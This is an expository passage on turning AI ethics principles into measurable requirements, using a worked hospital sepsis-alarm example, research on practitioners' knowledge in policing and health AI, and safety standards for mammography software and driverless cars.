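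The board then interprets each principle for each stage. Of the several ways courts can read a constitution, Taddeo and colleagues choose the teleological one, which means reading a provision so that it achieves its purpose. They reject literal reading because it can defeat that purpose, historical intent because no parliament enacted these principles, and comparison with earlier rulings because hardly any exist. A project must meet the resulting requirements before it moves to the next stage. Under the ministry's principle of human-centricity, for instance, a project might leave procurement only with an analysis of ethical risks, a plan for reducing them, and evidence that the supplier has a good record of sharing information.

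Finally, the board balances conflicting requirements by stating which principle takes precedence under which conditions. It can express this order through tolerance thresholds, which set how strictly a project must satisfy each requirement. An opaque supplier creates the same gap in responsibility whether the software schedules deliveries or helps to aim weapons, but the board would tolerate much less opacity for weapons because the consequences are far worse.

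The method is easy to apply to a hospital's sepsis alarm. In procurement, the hospital would have to see results from patients like its own. In operation, it would have to name the person who answers the alarm, and at retirement it would have to check that staff can still manage without the alarm. But the requirements in the paper are hypothetical, since no such board produced them. The paper also leaves open how anyone would verify them, so the hospital would still have much work to do.

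### A sepsis alarm for 400 patients

Many American hospitals use a commercial sepsis alarm, the Epic sepsis model, but the figures in the following calculation are invented. A hospital has 400 patients during one shift, and 5 per cent of them have sepsis, so 20 patients have it and 380 do not.

The alarm has a sensitivity of 80 per cent, meaning that it sounds for 80 per cent of the patients who have sepsis, so it detects 16 of the 20 and misses 4. Its specificity is 90 per cent, meaning that it stays silent for 90 per cent of the patients who do not have sepsis. It sounds for the other 10 per cent, giving 38 false alarms. The nurses therefore get 54 alarms, of which 16, or about 30 per cent, are correct.

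The figure is this low, even though the alarm is "90 per cent specific", because patients without sepsis outnumber the others by 19 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces many false alarms. If 20 per cent of the patients had sepsis, as might happen on a ward for people with weak immune systems, the same sensitivity and specificity would make 67 per cent of alarms right. A requirement that fixes only sensitivity and specificity therefore does not determine what share of the nurses' alarms will be right.

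"Do no harm" applies to both kinds of error. A missed patient may get antibiotics hours too late. A false alarm can lead to needless blood tests and drugs, and it takes a nurse away from someone else. After enough false alarms, nurses may also stop responding to the real ones. Asking what counts as avoiding harm thus gives the hospital two requirements. Suppose it settles on these:

- The alarm misses no more than 3 in every 20 patients with sepsis.
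- Nurses receive no more than 1.5 alarms each per shift, on average.

The hospital has 50 nurses on duty, one for every eight patients, and can adjust how readily the alarm sounds. The table gives the results for three settings.

| Setting (sensitivity / specificity) | Patients missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right | Alarms per nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive (90% / 80%) | 2 | 76 | 19% | 1.9 |
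| Middle (80% / 90%) | 4 | 38 | 30% | 1.1 |
| Strict (60% / 95%) | 8 | 19 | 39% | 0.6 |

None of the three settings satisfies both requirements. The sensitive setting exceeds only the limit on alarms, and the other two exceed only the limit on missed patients. The number of false alarms for each additional patient found also rises as the setting becomes more sensitive. Moving from strict to middle finds 4 more patients but adds 19 false alarms, or about 5 per patient. Moving from middle to sensitive finds 2 more patients but adds 38 false alarms, or 19 per patient.

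### When the requirements conflict

Van de Poel describes four strategies for conflicts between values, and the sepsis alarm can illustrate all of them.

Optimising means measuring every harm on one scale. If one missed patient is as bad as *w* false alarms, the total harm is *w* × missed patients + false alarms. The middle setting does less harm than the strict one if *w* is above 4.75, and less than the sensitive one if *w* is below 19. Anyone who picks the middle setting is acting as if *w* lay between those numbers, even if they have never thought about it. The calculation cannot supply *w*. *Principlism's Balancing Act* makes this objection to the whole tradition of Beauchamp and Childress, arguing that specifying and balancing both depend on a view of what is good and bad for people, which the four principles do not contain. In the hospital, part of the answer is factual, since a missed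 alarm matters less if nurses would usually notice the patient anyway, but the rest is a value judgement that someone has to take responsibility for.

Satisficing means setting a minimum for each value and accepting any design that meets them all. The hospital's two limits are of this kind. *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (2026) distinguishes conditions that conduct must fulfil from objectives that it can promote to a greater or lesser degree. Conditions are easier to audit, but they give no guidance when no design fulfils them and no reason to improve a design that already does.

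Respecification means returning to a higher level of the hierarchy and deriving a different requirement from it. The hospital limited alarms so that nurses could attend to their other patients, so it could instead limit interruptions at the bedside without limiting the total number of alarms. This allows innovation, the search for a design that avoids the original conflict. For example, a small central team could review each alarm from the sensitive setting before passing it on. If the team filtered out half of the 76 false alarms and none of the real ones, ward nurses would receive 56 alarms, or 1.1 each, and the alarm would still miss only 2 patients. The hospital would have to staff the team, and the assumption that it never dismisses a real case is optimistic.

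Sometimes the conflict is more between groups of people than between values. Intensive care doctors may want the alarm's sensitive setting and ward nurses the strict one, each for good reasons. One technique is to leave out any feature that some group strongly opposes and include those that nearly everyone wants. Another is negotiation, but as Van de Poel warns, it tends to favour the powerful. The patients whom the alarm would miss cannot take part, because nobody knows yet who they are.

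Suppose the hospital cannot pay for a central team this year. It has to relax one requirement, and it should give patients and staff a record of why. Taddeo and colleagues propose a conditional order of precedence that suits such a record well, which could look as follows.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To spare patients avoidable harm from late treatment, and from alarms that distract or exhaust the staff |
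| Decision | Middle setting on general wards, sensitive setting on the cancer ward |
| Precedence | Where about 5% of patients have sepsis, the alarm limit comes first; where 20% do, finding cases comes first |
| Cost | On general wards, about 2 more missed patients per 400 than with the sensitive setting |
| Compensation | Nurses on general wards keep checking every patient at fixed times |
| Alternatives | Sensitive setting everywhere (1.9 alarms per nurse); central team (no budget before next year) |
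| Responsible | The medical director, after hearing nurses, doctors and a patients' panel |
| Review | In six months, or earlier if the alarm misses more than 1 in 5 patients or nurses leave alarms unanswered |

Organisations will be most tempted to leave out the entry on drawbacks. Without it, a later reader cannot tell whether the hospital considered the missed patients.

A checkable requirement also has to state how much evidence is enough. If a trial includes 20 patients with sepsis and the alarm finds 16, its true sensitivity could plausibly be from about 58 to 92 per cent. If it finds 160 out of 200, the range narrows to about 74 to 85 per cent. A hospital that requires the alarm to miss no more than 1 in 5 cases therefore also has to specify how many cases the test must include.

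### Meeting the requirement and missing the principle

Even a large trial with good results can measure the wrong thing. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) uses the social science concept of a construct, which is something nobody can observe directly, such as poverty or teaching ability, and that researchers infer from things they can observe. Every such inference rests on assumptions. Construct validity is the degree to which the resulting measurement captures the construct.

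One example from medicine is software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The aim was to find those with the greatest needs, but the software predicted who would cost the most. Costs depend on whether people can get treatment as well as on how ill they are, so the software could predict costs very accurately and still miss patients with the greatest needs. Black patients had much lower past costs than white patients with comparable needs, so the software ranked them too low, and only 18 per cent of the patients it selected were Black.

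Jacobs and Wallach break construct validity down into seven aspects, which a hospital can turn into questions about its figure for missed patients:

- Face validity: does the figure look plausible to an experienced nurse?
- Content validity: does it include everything that matters about finding sepsis, and nothing else?
- Convergent validity: does it agree with other sound measures, such as an expert panel's review of the patients' notes?
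- Discriminant validity: does it partly measure something else, such as how often staff take blood samples?
- Predictive validity: do the patients whom the alarm flags go on to have the outcomes one would expect?
- Hypothesis validity: does it support what doctors already know about sepsis?
- Consequential validity: what happens once people start to use the figure?

Content validity is the most likely to cause trouble. Suppose the hospital counts a patient as found if the alarm sounded at any time during the stay. Of the 16 patients found, 10 might already have been on antibiotics when it sounded, because a doctor had noticed the signs. The alarm could then have led to earlier treatment for only 6 of the 20 patients, so its sensitivity for that purpose would be 30 per cent, not 80. A better requirement would count only alarms that sound before treatment starts.

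Measurements should also be stable. Jacobs and Wallach mention an experienced New York teacher whose effectiveness score was 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, although the teaching probably hadn't changed that much. An alarm that switches between high and low risk while the patient's condition stays the same would be similarly suspect.

Some disagreements about measures are about values. If doctors and patients differ over whether a frightening night of needless tests counts as harm, better statistics will not settle the question. Jacobs and Wallach, like Whittlestone and colleagues, want people to argue about such questions openly rather than leave them hidden in a formula. Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo (2024), in *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence*, add that an organisation that measures compliance only in numbers will probably comply only superficially. Besides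 counting alarms, the hospital could ask nurses which ones they ignored and why.

### Defining the principle down

A dishonest or merely complacent organisation could use all of this to set a requirement it already meets. For example, a hospital that has used the middle setting for a year, and knows that the alarm misses 4 patients in 20, might now define "safe" as missing no more than 4 in 20. The requirement is precise and anyone can check it, but the hospital passes without changing anything.

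Richardson's conditions do not prevent this, and Beauchamp and Childress warn that a specification can be arbitrary or partial. Reflective equilibrium may even make it easier. Hahn (2016), in *From Worked-out Practice to Justified Norms by Producing a Reflective Equilibrium*, describes the method as justifying general norms by adjusting them to an existing practice. Practice deserves some weight because it reflects what people have found workable, but a hospital that consults only its own practice will mostly endorse what it already does. Morley and colleagues, in *Ethics as a service* (2021), see a risk that developers who control the whole process will use it purely for show. Precise rules carry another risk, because treating ethics as compliance with rules encourages people to look for loopholes, as Ferdman and Ratti (2024) observe in *What do we teach to engineering students*.

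The most developed safeguard is the independent board that Taddeo and colleagues propose. The board makes it harder to pick a convenient interpretation, and it keeps institutions from passing hard choices down to employees who lack the time or training to make them. Blanchard and colleagues criticise the US Defense Innovation Unit for passing choices down in this way, because its guidance asks project teams whether they have "clearly defined tasks" without giving criteria for a good answer. Independence is difficult to arrange, however, because the people who know enough to sit on such a board often have ties to the institution. Taddeo and colleagues disclose that the Ministry of Defence sponsored their research and that Taddeo sits on its ethics advisory board.

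Other safeguards concern the process. Morley and colleagues favour regular procedures and reasons that a company can defend in public. Setting the limit before seeing the trial results also prevents a hospital from fitting the limit to them, which is a good reason for the AI Act's rule on setting thresholds beforehand. That rule helps less with a system already in use, because its results are known. The hospital should then at least have to justify the limit by comparing it with an outside benchmark, such as results from other hospitals or from nurses working without the alarm.

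Designers can also start specifying requirements without asking whether the system should be built at all. After the lecture on hens, someone in the audience asked whether a designer who cared about animal welfare should be designing battery cages. According to the Delft Design for Values Institute, Van de Poel agreed that the question was important but said his approach did not cover it. A police force could likewise specify accuracy, signs and officer training for live facial recognition in great detail without asking whether to put cameras on a particular street. In *Guidelines for the Ethical Development of AI and Big Data Systems*, Brey, Lundgren and colleagues address this by testing a project's objectives against the ethical requirements at the start. They say developers should stop the project if the two are inherently incompatible, as with some covert surveillance.

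None of these proposals comes with evidence that it changes what organisations do, and a determined organisation could probably get round each of them. Leaving the principle unspecified would still be worse, because a hospital that promises only to "do no harm" can claim to have kept its promise whatever happens. If it also puts "no more than 4 in 20" in writing, patients' families, journalists and regulators have a figure to challenge.

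## Learning from the people who will use the system

The hospital in the sepsis example limited alarms to 1.5 per nurse per shift. To defend that limit, it needs to know how many alarms a nurse can answer properly on a busy night and what happens to the rest. Ethics guidelines do not contain this information, and the company that sells the alarm may not have it either. The nurses know, but perhaps nobody has asked them. Researchers have several methods for collecting what practitioners know, but practitioners' answers also reflect habit and self-interest, so the hospital has to check them against theory and the views of the people the system affects.

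### What practitioners know

Practitioners know where work departs from written procedure. Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*, brought together 15 people from the police, 11 community representatives and 4 academics to judge 13 uses of AI in British policing. One use was software that searches footage from officers' body-worn cameras for misconduct. Participants pointed out that the cameras are sometimes off, and that bad officers in particular may choose when to record. A force that requires the software to review all footage could therefore still miss misconduct that was never recorded.

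Practitioners also know how little time they have. When the groups discussed software that transcribes interviews with victims, one practitioner asked, "how much time is being saved if everything is being checked over?" A police force that buys the software to save time may lose that saving if it requires an officer to check every transcript. The car industry has a similar problem. *Operational ethics guidelines on use cases related to human behaviour and cognition* (Bayerl, Lawlor and colleagues, 2026) reports that manual safety checks before a software release can take weeks, and that cutting corners to release faster is a growing practice.

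Some errors don't show up in the data. Police in several countries use tools to predict which victims of domestic violence are at risk of further attacks. If officers prevent an attack but nobody records what they did, the case later looks low-risk. An analyst who has only the dataset would count the correct warning as a false alarm, but an officer who worked on the case could explain what happened. Conversely, one interviewee in *Human-AI Interaction in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (Baka, Krischer and colleagues, 2026) described a model that had accuracy scores of 99 per cent but was of little use in practice.

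Finally, insiders can say who takes part in a decision. A police force may have a team that works on racial bias, but Jorgensen and colleagues write that such teams often work apart from the teams introducing AI, and that managers and technical staff usually make the decisions. Someone who read only the force's published policy might assume the two teams talk to each other.

### Ways of finding it out

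Most researchers start with interviews. In a semi-structured interview, they bring a list of topics but can follow up on whatever the person says. Wubineh, Deriba and Gemeda (2026), in *Ethical concerns and strategies for implementing artificial intelligence in healthcare*, reviewed 22 empirical studies and found semi-structured interviews in nine, focus groups in five and workshops in three. Interviews can also establish facts. For *Mapping the Probabilistic AI Ecosystem in Criminal Justice in England and Wales* (2025), researchers compiled a map of AI tools from public sources, then held 16 interviews, including nine with officers from seven police forces, partly to learn about tools missing from the map.

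In interviews, people tend to describe the official version of their work, so it helps to ask about a particular case. A hospital will probably learn more from asking "When did you last overrule the software, and what happened next?" than from asking "Do you feel able to overrule the software?"

Observation brings researchers even closer to the daily work. A researcher can sit with radiologists for several shifts and note when they open the software's score, how long they look at images with a low score, and what they do when the system is slow. This reveals habits the radiologists no longer notice and so would not mention. But it takes a lot of time, people may be more careful while someone is watching, and the institution has to let the researcher in. Wubineh and colleagues do not mention workplace observation among the methods of their 22 studies, but they excluded case studies, which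 would be expected to include it.

In a workshop, people with different knowledge can question each other. Jorgensen and colleagues divided participants into six mixed groups and regrouped them after lunch. For each use of AI, a group received an information sheet with a real example, the goals and the known risks. The group then marked the use green (deploy with minimal checks), amber (deploy only in a specific context and with rigorous checks) or red (do not deploy), and wrote down its reasons, conditions and ideas for monitoring. The organisers did not record the conversations, so that people could speak freely. The 76 completed worksheets therefore show what each group agreed to write, but not who disagreed.

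Z-Inspection is a more formal method, which Zicari and colleagues introduced in 2021. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) lists its three phases as Set Up, Assess and Resolve. The organisers first assemble a team from several disciplines and agree on a framework. The team then examines the developer's claims and the evidence for them, and maps each problem to ethical principles. These principles include the seven requirements of the EU's expert group, according to *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024). The process ends with recommendations.

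Much of the work in the Assess phase goes into sociotechnical scenarios. According to *Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (2026), which reports an assessment of a tool for predicting diabetes from genetic data, a scenario describes the system's aim, the people involved and their expectations, the process in which they use the system, and the technology. For software that reads mammograms, a scenario might follow one examination from the X-ray room to the letter the woman receives, on a day when one of the radiologists is ill. The team would then have to say who reads the images that day, a question they would not have faced if they had worked only from a list of principles.

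*Getting Ready for the EU AI Act in Healthcare* (2025) recommends Z-Inspection as preparation for complying with the Act and says that it improved alignment with ethical principles and increased trust among those involved. The evidence it cites for this comes from Zicari's own group, so an independent test would be useful.

An assessment also depends on who carries it out. In *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021), eight researchers and engineers applied the EU group's list of questions to a driver-assistance system. Two wrote a draft, two refined it with attention to ethics, and four checked it from an industrial perspective. The division of labour was sensible, but all eight were authors of the paper, and none took part as a driver or pedestrian.

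### The AIOLIA project

AIOLIA, an EU-funded research project, has produced one of the most detailed records of practitioners turning principles into measures. Bayerl and colleagues report on its six European use cases.

| Who uses the system | What it does | Principles the team chose |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | Reads chest X-rays; helps surgeons plan repairs of the aorta | Accountability; avoiding harm; transparency and explainability |
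| Car safety engineers | Suggests hazards and gaps in a safety analysis | Robustness and reliability; human oversight; avoiding over-reliance and loss of skill |
| Personnel staff | Estimates how easily employees fall for fraudulent emails | Fairness; transparency and explainability; avoiding over-reliance and loss of skill |
| Security professionals | Detects harmful or illegal content | Accountability; fairness; freedom of expression |
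| Private individuals | Plays a character or helps with daily habits | Safety; privacy; autonomy; well-being |
| Therapists and patients | Imitates a dead relative or an attacker on video | Avoiding harm; autonomy; accountability |

The work had two cycles. From July to October 2025, academic and industrial partners split each principle into components, such as auditability under accountability. For each component they listed technical measures, such as logs and override buttons, and organisational ones, such as training and approval procedures. The industrial partners generally drafted the lists and the academics reviewed them. Four teams relied mainly on interviews, the car safety team used workshops and hands-on sessions, and the deepfake therapy team drew on earlier publications. From November 2025 to January 2026, the teams reviewed a joint draft, and the lead authors held validation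 meetings with four of them. The security and therapy teams had no meeting because key people were on leave.

The result was 12 principles, 37 components and 175 measures, 101 of them technical and 74 organisational. The number of components is best treated as approximate, because the paper's list by use case has 57 entries. Fairness and autonomy had the most measures, with 24 each, and accountability had 22.

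Human oversight was the only principle with no organisational measures, even though an override button is of little use without someone who has the time and authority to press it. The evidence for this gap is limited, because only the car safety team chose human oversight as a principle, and it contributed just eight measures. That team listed its policies on shared responsibility under over-reliance and loss of skill. The summary of oversight across all the cases does include organisational measures, such as defined roles and training for reviewers. The practitioners had therefore considered people's part in oversight, but a manager who looked up "human oversight" in the tally would find only technical measures.

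Teams often placed the same idea at different levels. Privacy was a principle for the virtual assistant team, but the doctors' team made it a component of avoiding harm, and the therapy team made it a component of autonomy. The doctors' team also listed human oversight as a component of accountability, and the car safety team did the reverse. The same word could also mean different things. For the virtual assistant team, "safety" meant protecting users, whereas Bayerl and colleagues read the EU group's heading as mainly about the safety of the system.

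### "A tidy principle-based framework is an illusion"

Bayerl and colleagues argue that principles are not separate branches of ethics, because their meaning changes with the setting, one component can serve several of them, and one principle can be part of another. Other concerns, such as human rights, can become just as important in a particular case. They write that the framework largely breaks down in practice, and that ethicists and engineers need a continuing dialogue rather than a manager's checklist.

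The overlaps are real, but the method may have exaggerated them. At an earlier stage, the project had asked for the three most important principles in each case. It then asked the teams to name at least three components of each principle. Only the team working on virtual assistants had more than three principles, so the others may have listed further concerns as components. The doctors' team, for example, may well consider human oversight as important as accountability.

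According to the same chapter, the concerns the teams raised were very similar to those in established frameworks, so the argument does not show that principles are useless. It does undermine the habit of filing every measure under a single principle and counting the entries. For instance, a log of a radiologist's decisions supports accountability and oversight, but it also records how that radiologist works, which raises a question of privacy. It makes more sense to describe the log once and note every principle it helps or harms.

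### Risk, ethics and the four steps

Bayerl and colleagues found that the industrial partners talked more naturally about risk than about ethics. Companies already manage risks, while questions about ethics can sound like a search for faults and make people defensive. This is the project team's impression, since nobody compared the two approaches in similar meetings, but it is plausible and easy to act on.

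Talking about risk has a drawback that the paper does not discuss. Its list of what can go wrong includes harm to patients and users, but also lawsuits, lost reputation and lost business. In a meeting about "our risks", people may think first of the risks to the organisation. If police wrongly stop someone who never complains, that person loses a good deal but the force may lose nothing. Whoever leads the meeting should therefore ask who would suffer from each risk.

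From this experience the authors derive a process with four steps, which they illustrate with transparency:

1. Identify the principles that matter for the system, here transparency.
2. Split each principle into components, here traceability, explainability and communication.
3. Create practical measures for each component. For traceability, these could be logs, data labels and documentation.
4. Validate the result. In the example, a review notices that organisational measures are missing and adds a governance body to guide how the organisation buys and deploys the system.

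For every measure, the team also records how to achieve it, how to tell whether it has been fulfilled, what could get in the way, and who is responsible.

The steps resemble the values hierarchy and mostly add good project management. The team writes down its disagreements, marks measures for unfinished systems as preliminary, and plans later reviews. But many of the measures are still far from being requirements. For example, "keep logs" becomes checkable only when someone has decided what to log, how long to keep it and who reads it. Bayerl and colleagues say they cannot establish whether the measures are sufficient or effective.

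### Developers and clinicians see different problems

Practitioners' answers depend heavily on where they work in the chain from laboratory to patient. For *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (2021), Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues interviewed 21 scientists and engineers who worked with AI at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Each received a summary of the Australian government's eight AI principles before the interview. The interviewers then focused on the three or four principles most relevant to that person's work and asked how these had come up, how the person had dealt with them and what tools would help.

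Reliability and safety came up in 19 of the 21 interviews, transparency and explainability in 18, privacy and security in 17, and accountability in 13. Contestability, meaning a timely way for people to challenge a system's output, came up in only 8, and human-centred values such as autonomy and human rights in 3. Developers probably raised these less often because they work mostly with data and models and seldom meet anyone who wants to challenge an output. A low count does not mean that they reject a principle, because each interview centred on only a few.

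The interviews also revealed motives that a list of principles would not show. One participant described splitting genetic data across several machines so that none holds a whole genome. This protects privacy, but the participant said that researchers do it because it is faster. People are much more likely to keep meeting a requirement when a deadline is close if it also makes their work easier, so such requirements are worth looking for. Other participants avoided sensitive data because it was too difficult to work with. That also protects privacy, but it may leave a model without the data it needs.

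In six of the studies that Wubineh and colleagues reviewed, opaque systems caused difficulties, particularly when staff struggled to interpret the results or explain them to patients. Transparency can be a property of the model for a developer, but for a doctor it is partly a matter of what to tell the patient.

Baka and colleagues interviewed 21 people working on health AI in 13 low- and middle-income countries, including Kenya, Indonesia and Colombia. The interviewees were researchers and entrepreneurs, not clinicians, but they worked close to where people would use the systems. They warned that models often depend on data from richer countries and can fail in local clinics despite good test results. They wanted local experts to review the output and local communities to help design the systems. Most of them came from projects with the same Canadian funder, so they may agree with each other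 more than people in the field generally do.

Some police officers are also wary of AI. Jorgensen and colleagues cite interviews from 2024 with 40 practitioners at Police Scotland, who were averse to facial recognition and to tools that predict individual risk, and worried that a focus on data would erode community policing. Participants in the mixed workshop in 2026 were more accepting. The two groups came from different settings and answered different questions, so this does little to show that communities like police AI more than officers do, but it does show that a force cannot guess its officers' views from their job.

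### What practitioners cannot supply

Professionals tend to propose the measures they know. In AIOLIA's case on fraudulent emails, the team observed that data scientists will probably propose technical solutions and lawyers will probably propose governance. A hospital that sends only its IT department to a workshop on oversight should expect proposals to improve the screen rather than to hire another radiologist.

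Practitioners also have their own interests. A company that sells software for reading X-rays took part in AIOLIA's medical case. It knows its product well, but it would also have to pay for demanding measures. In the security case, the information came from developers and a non-governmental organisation, and the professionals who use such tools could not share sensitive details. The "practitioner knowledge" in a study may therefore come largely from suppliers.

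Practitioners do not speak for the people these systems affect. A radiologist can say what a false alarm does to the clinic's schedule, but may never have waited two weeks for a biopsy result. A safety engineer knows how a car brakes, but not how a blind pedestrian decides it is safe to cross. An officer has usually made many stops without ever having been stopped by police. The partners in AIOLIA's medical case admitted that their discussions still largely lacked the views of clinicians and patients on explainability.

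### How affected people, theory and practice correct each other

The police workshop shows what affected people can add. The three groups that rated live facial recognition all marked it amber. They wanted police to use it only against crimes that do serious harm, not for cannabis use, for example. They also looked for bias that an accuracy test would miss, in who is on the watchlist and where police put the cameras. A group discussing tools that predict who will become a victim warned that people see Black women as less vulnerable, so the training data could carry that prejudice into the predictions.

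People who are invited to contribute may still need help to do so. Some community representatives at first needed encouragement to speak because they felt they lacked technical knowledge. Many of the police had about as little technical knowledge but needed less encouragement. The organisers had tried to balance police and community representatives in each group, and during the sessions they moved between groups and drew in quieter people.

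Jorgensen and colleagues could do less about who was missing from the workshop. They had recruited mainly through the networks of a police programme on race, so people who refuse to work with the police were absent, and one participant noted that young people were too. They therefore warn that any police force citing the workshop as proof of community support would be misusing it. A taxi company or a hospital would face the same difficulty, because the organisations of blind people, cyclists or patients it can invite represent only some of the people the system affects.

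Theory helps by raising questions that participants have not considered. A developer who has never thought about how people could challenge an output may do so on seeing "contestability" in a list. Research can also correct conclusions that people draw in good faith from experience. An officer may take a rise in arrests on a street as proof that the software sent patrols to the right place, but more patrols lead to more recorded crime, which leads the software to send still more patrols. Similarly, the workshop participants could demand that facial recognition be free of racial bias, but it took a commissioned study to find that the system Essex Police used performed significantly differently for Black people. The force paused its deployments in March 2026.

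Practical experience can also correct theory. Although researchers have criticised software that maps crime hotspots for years, the workshop participants accepted its aim of planning where to send officers. They objected to the reliance on arrest data and to treating more arrests as success. That points to different requirements, such as using other data and measuring harm. This mutual correction is reflective equilibrium with more people taking part, and no side's view automatically prevails. If nurses say that they can handle only one alarm per shift, the hospital should believe them about the workload, but it still has to ask what happens to the patients whom a stricter alarm would miss.

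Sometimes people object to using a system at all. All four groups that rated software for predicting reoffending marked it red, objecting to the idea itself. They doubted that it would prevent any crime, and some suggested asking instead what would help a person not to reoffend, such as housing or work. No accuracy threshold would have met that objection. The workshop's form had a box for "do not deploy", but AIOLIA's four steps start from a planned deployment. An organisation that follows them should therefore decide whether to deploy before the first step.

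## Setting the safety standard

Nobody can check whether a system is "safe" until someone specifies which harm to count, what to compare the system with, and what rate of harm is tolerable. "The software must not miss more cancers than two radiologists would" includes a harm and a comparison. It also needs a tolerance, because results vary by chance and a hospital has to know how large a shortfall it would accept. Medicine, transport and policing specify these three elements differently.

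| | Mammogram reader | Driverless taxi | Live facial recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Missed cancers, needless recalls | Crashes, by severity | False alerts that can lead to wrongful stops |
| Comparison | Radiologists without the software | A human driver, either average or "careful and competent" | None; police use a fixed limit |
| Tolerated rate | Researchers set a margin for each trial | No figure in Great Britain | In UK guidance, fewer than 1 false alert per 1,000 passers-by |

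### Benefit against risk in medicine

Medical regulators accept that devices carry some risk. EU device law requires the manufacturer to show, with clinical evidence, that the remaining risks are acceptable when weighed against the benefits to patients. The evidence has to fit the intended purpose, because software that has been shown to work well as a radiologist's assistant may still be unsafe when it reads scans alone.

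The best evidence on breast screening comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's public screening programme. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination, which is standard practice there. In the other group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists in this group detect suspicious areas.

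The main outcome of the MASAI trial was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one. MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tested whether the new method was worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed beforehand, in this case 20 per cent.

There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18. Since all of it lies below 1.20, the software narrowly passed. The result is compatible with anything from a 35 per cent fall in interval cancers to an 18 per cent rise, so it does not establish that the software prevents them.

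The margin is a value judgement about how many more interval cancers would be acceptable. Twenty per cent of 1.76 per 1,000 is about 0.35, or one more woman with an interval cancer for every 2,800 screened. The researchers would call the software "non-inferior" if they could rule out a larger increase. Accepting that risk makes sense only if the software has other benefits. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, cites earlier MASAI results in which radiologists had 44 per cent less reading to do and found 29 per cent more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0.

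False alarms hardly changed, with specificity at 98.5 per cent in both groups. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which clinics recalled 2.2 per cent of those screened with the software and 2.0 per cent of those screened without it.

Sensitivity rose from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so with the software it is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55). Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2. The next screening would probably have found many of the other additional cancers, in which case the women were diagnosed earlier. Some may have been tumours that would never have caused problems, and finding those raises sensitivity just as much. The expert panel thinks the benefit is genuine because most of the additional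 cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Results from later screening rounds would be stronger evidence.

The comparison also limits where the result applies. MASAI compared mammogram readings by radiologists using software with readings by two radiologists without it. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so a clinic there would be replacing a different procedure.

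### When the model changes

MASAI tested version 1.7 of the program Transpara. Version 2.1 is the newest in the retrospective study *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. It gave the top score of 10 to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, compared with 87.1 per cent for the old version. For interval cancers, the share was 44.5 per cent with the new version and 45.0 per cent with the old. The update therefore helped with cancers that radiologists already find, but not with those they miss. Under MASAI's procedure, the top score also determines whether a second radiologist looks at the images, so an update can change how the clinic works.

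Repeating a trial of 100,000 women for every version is impractical, since a version may be obsolete before the trial's interval cancers have appeared. Regulators therefore let manufacturers get some changes approved in advance. In the United States, a manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" that describes the intended changes, how it will develop and test them, what results they must achieve, and how they could affect patients. Once the Food and Drug Administration has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The EU's AI Act similarly requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but for systems that keep learning after sale, this excludes changes that the provider specified at the first assessment. Under EU device law, manufacturers must still submit significant changes to the notified body.

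These plans should compare each new version of the software with the version that had clinical evidence. If each version were instead allowed to miss up to 2 per cent more cancers than the one before, the software could miss 22 per cent more than the original after ten updates, although every update met the limit. Plans should also make the comparison separately for groups such as women with dense breasts.

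### Which human driver?

Transport regulators cannot weigh risk against the benefit to a patient, so they usually compare a driverless car with a human driver, but it is difficult to decide how good that driver should be. The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform in Great Britain, considered requiring the car to be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. Everyone who responded to them agreed that driverless cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed on how much safer.

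The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to write a Statement of Safety Principles, which must aim for cars that are at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers and for better road safety overall. In June 2026 the Department for Transport published a draft for consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026). The Act allows a higher standard, but the draft proposes only that the cars match such drivers.

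This is stricter than matching the average, because the average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. If, to use invented numbers, those drivers covered 5 per cent of the miles and accounted for 40 per cent of the deaths, the other drivers' death rate per mile would be 63 per cent of the average (60/95). A driverless car that only just beat the average would then be much more dangerous than a sober, attentive driver.

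Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence still thought the standard was too low for a machine that never gets tired. The department replies that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard. A higher standard would also go beyond a draft United Nations regulation that uses the same careful-driver standard, and could delay cars that might save lives. The argument about delay is good for a company that has already shown its cars to be safer, but weak for a newcomer without a safety record.

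The draft defines careful and competent driving through ten principles, most of them about behaviour. For example, the cars should:

- obey traffic law and the Highway Code
- anticipate hazards and respond to them
- behave in ways that other road users can predict
- take particular care around those most at risk, such as pedestrians and cyclists
- drive themselves only under the conditions for which their makers designed them

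The department considered but rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British trials are too small to give statistically significant results soon, crash rates differ between types of road, and some police forces have had problems recording collisions. Crash figures also come too late to help a minister decide whether to let the cars onto the road.

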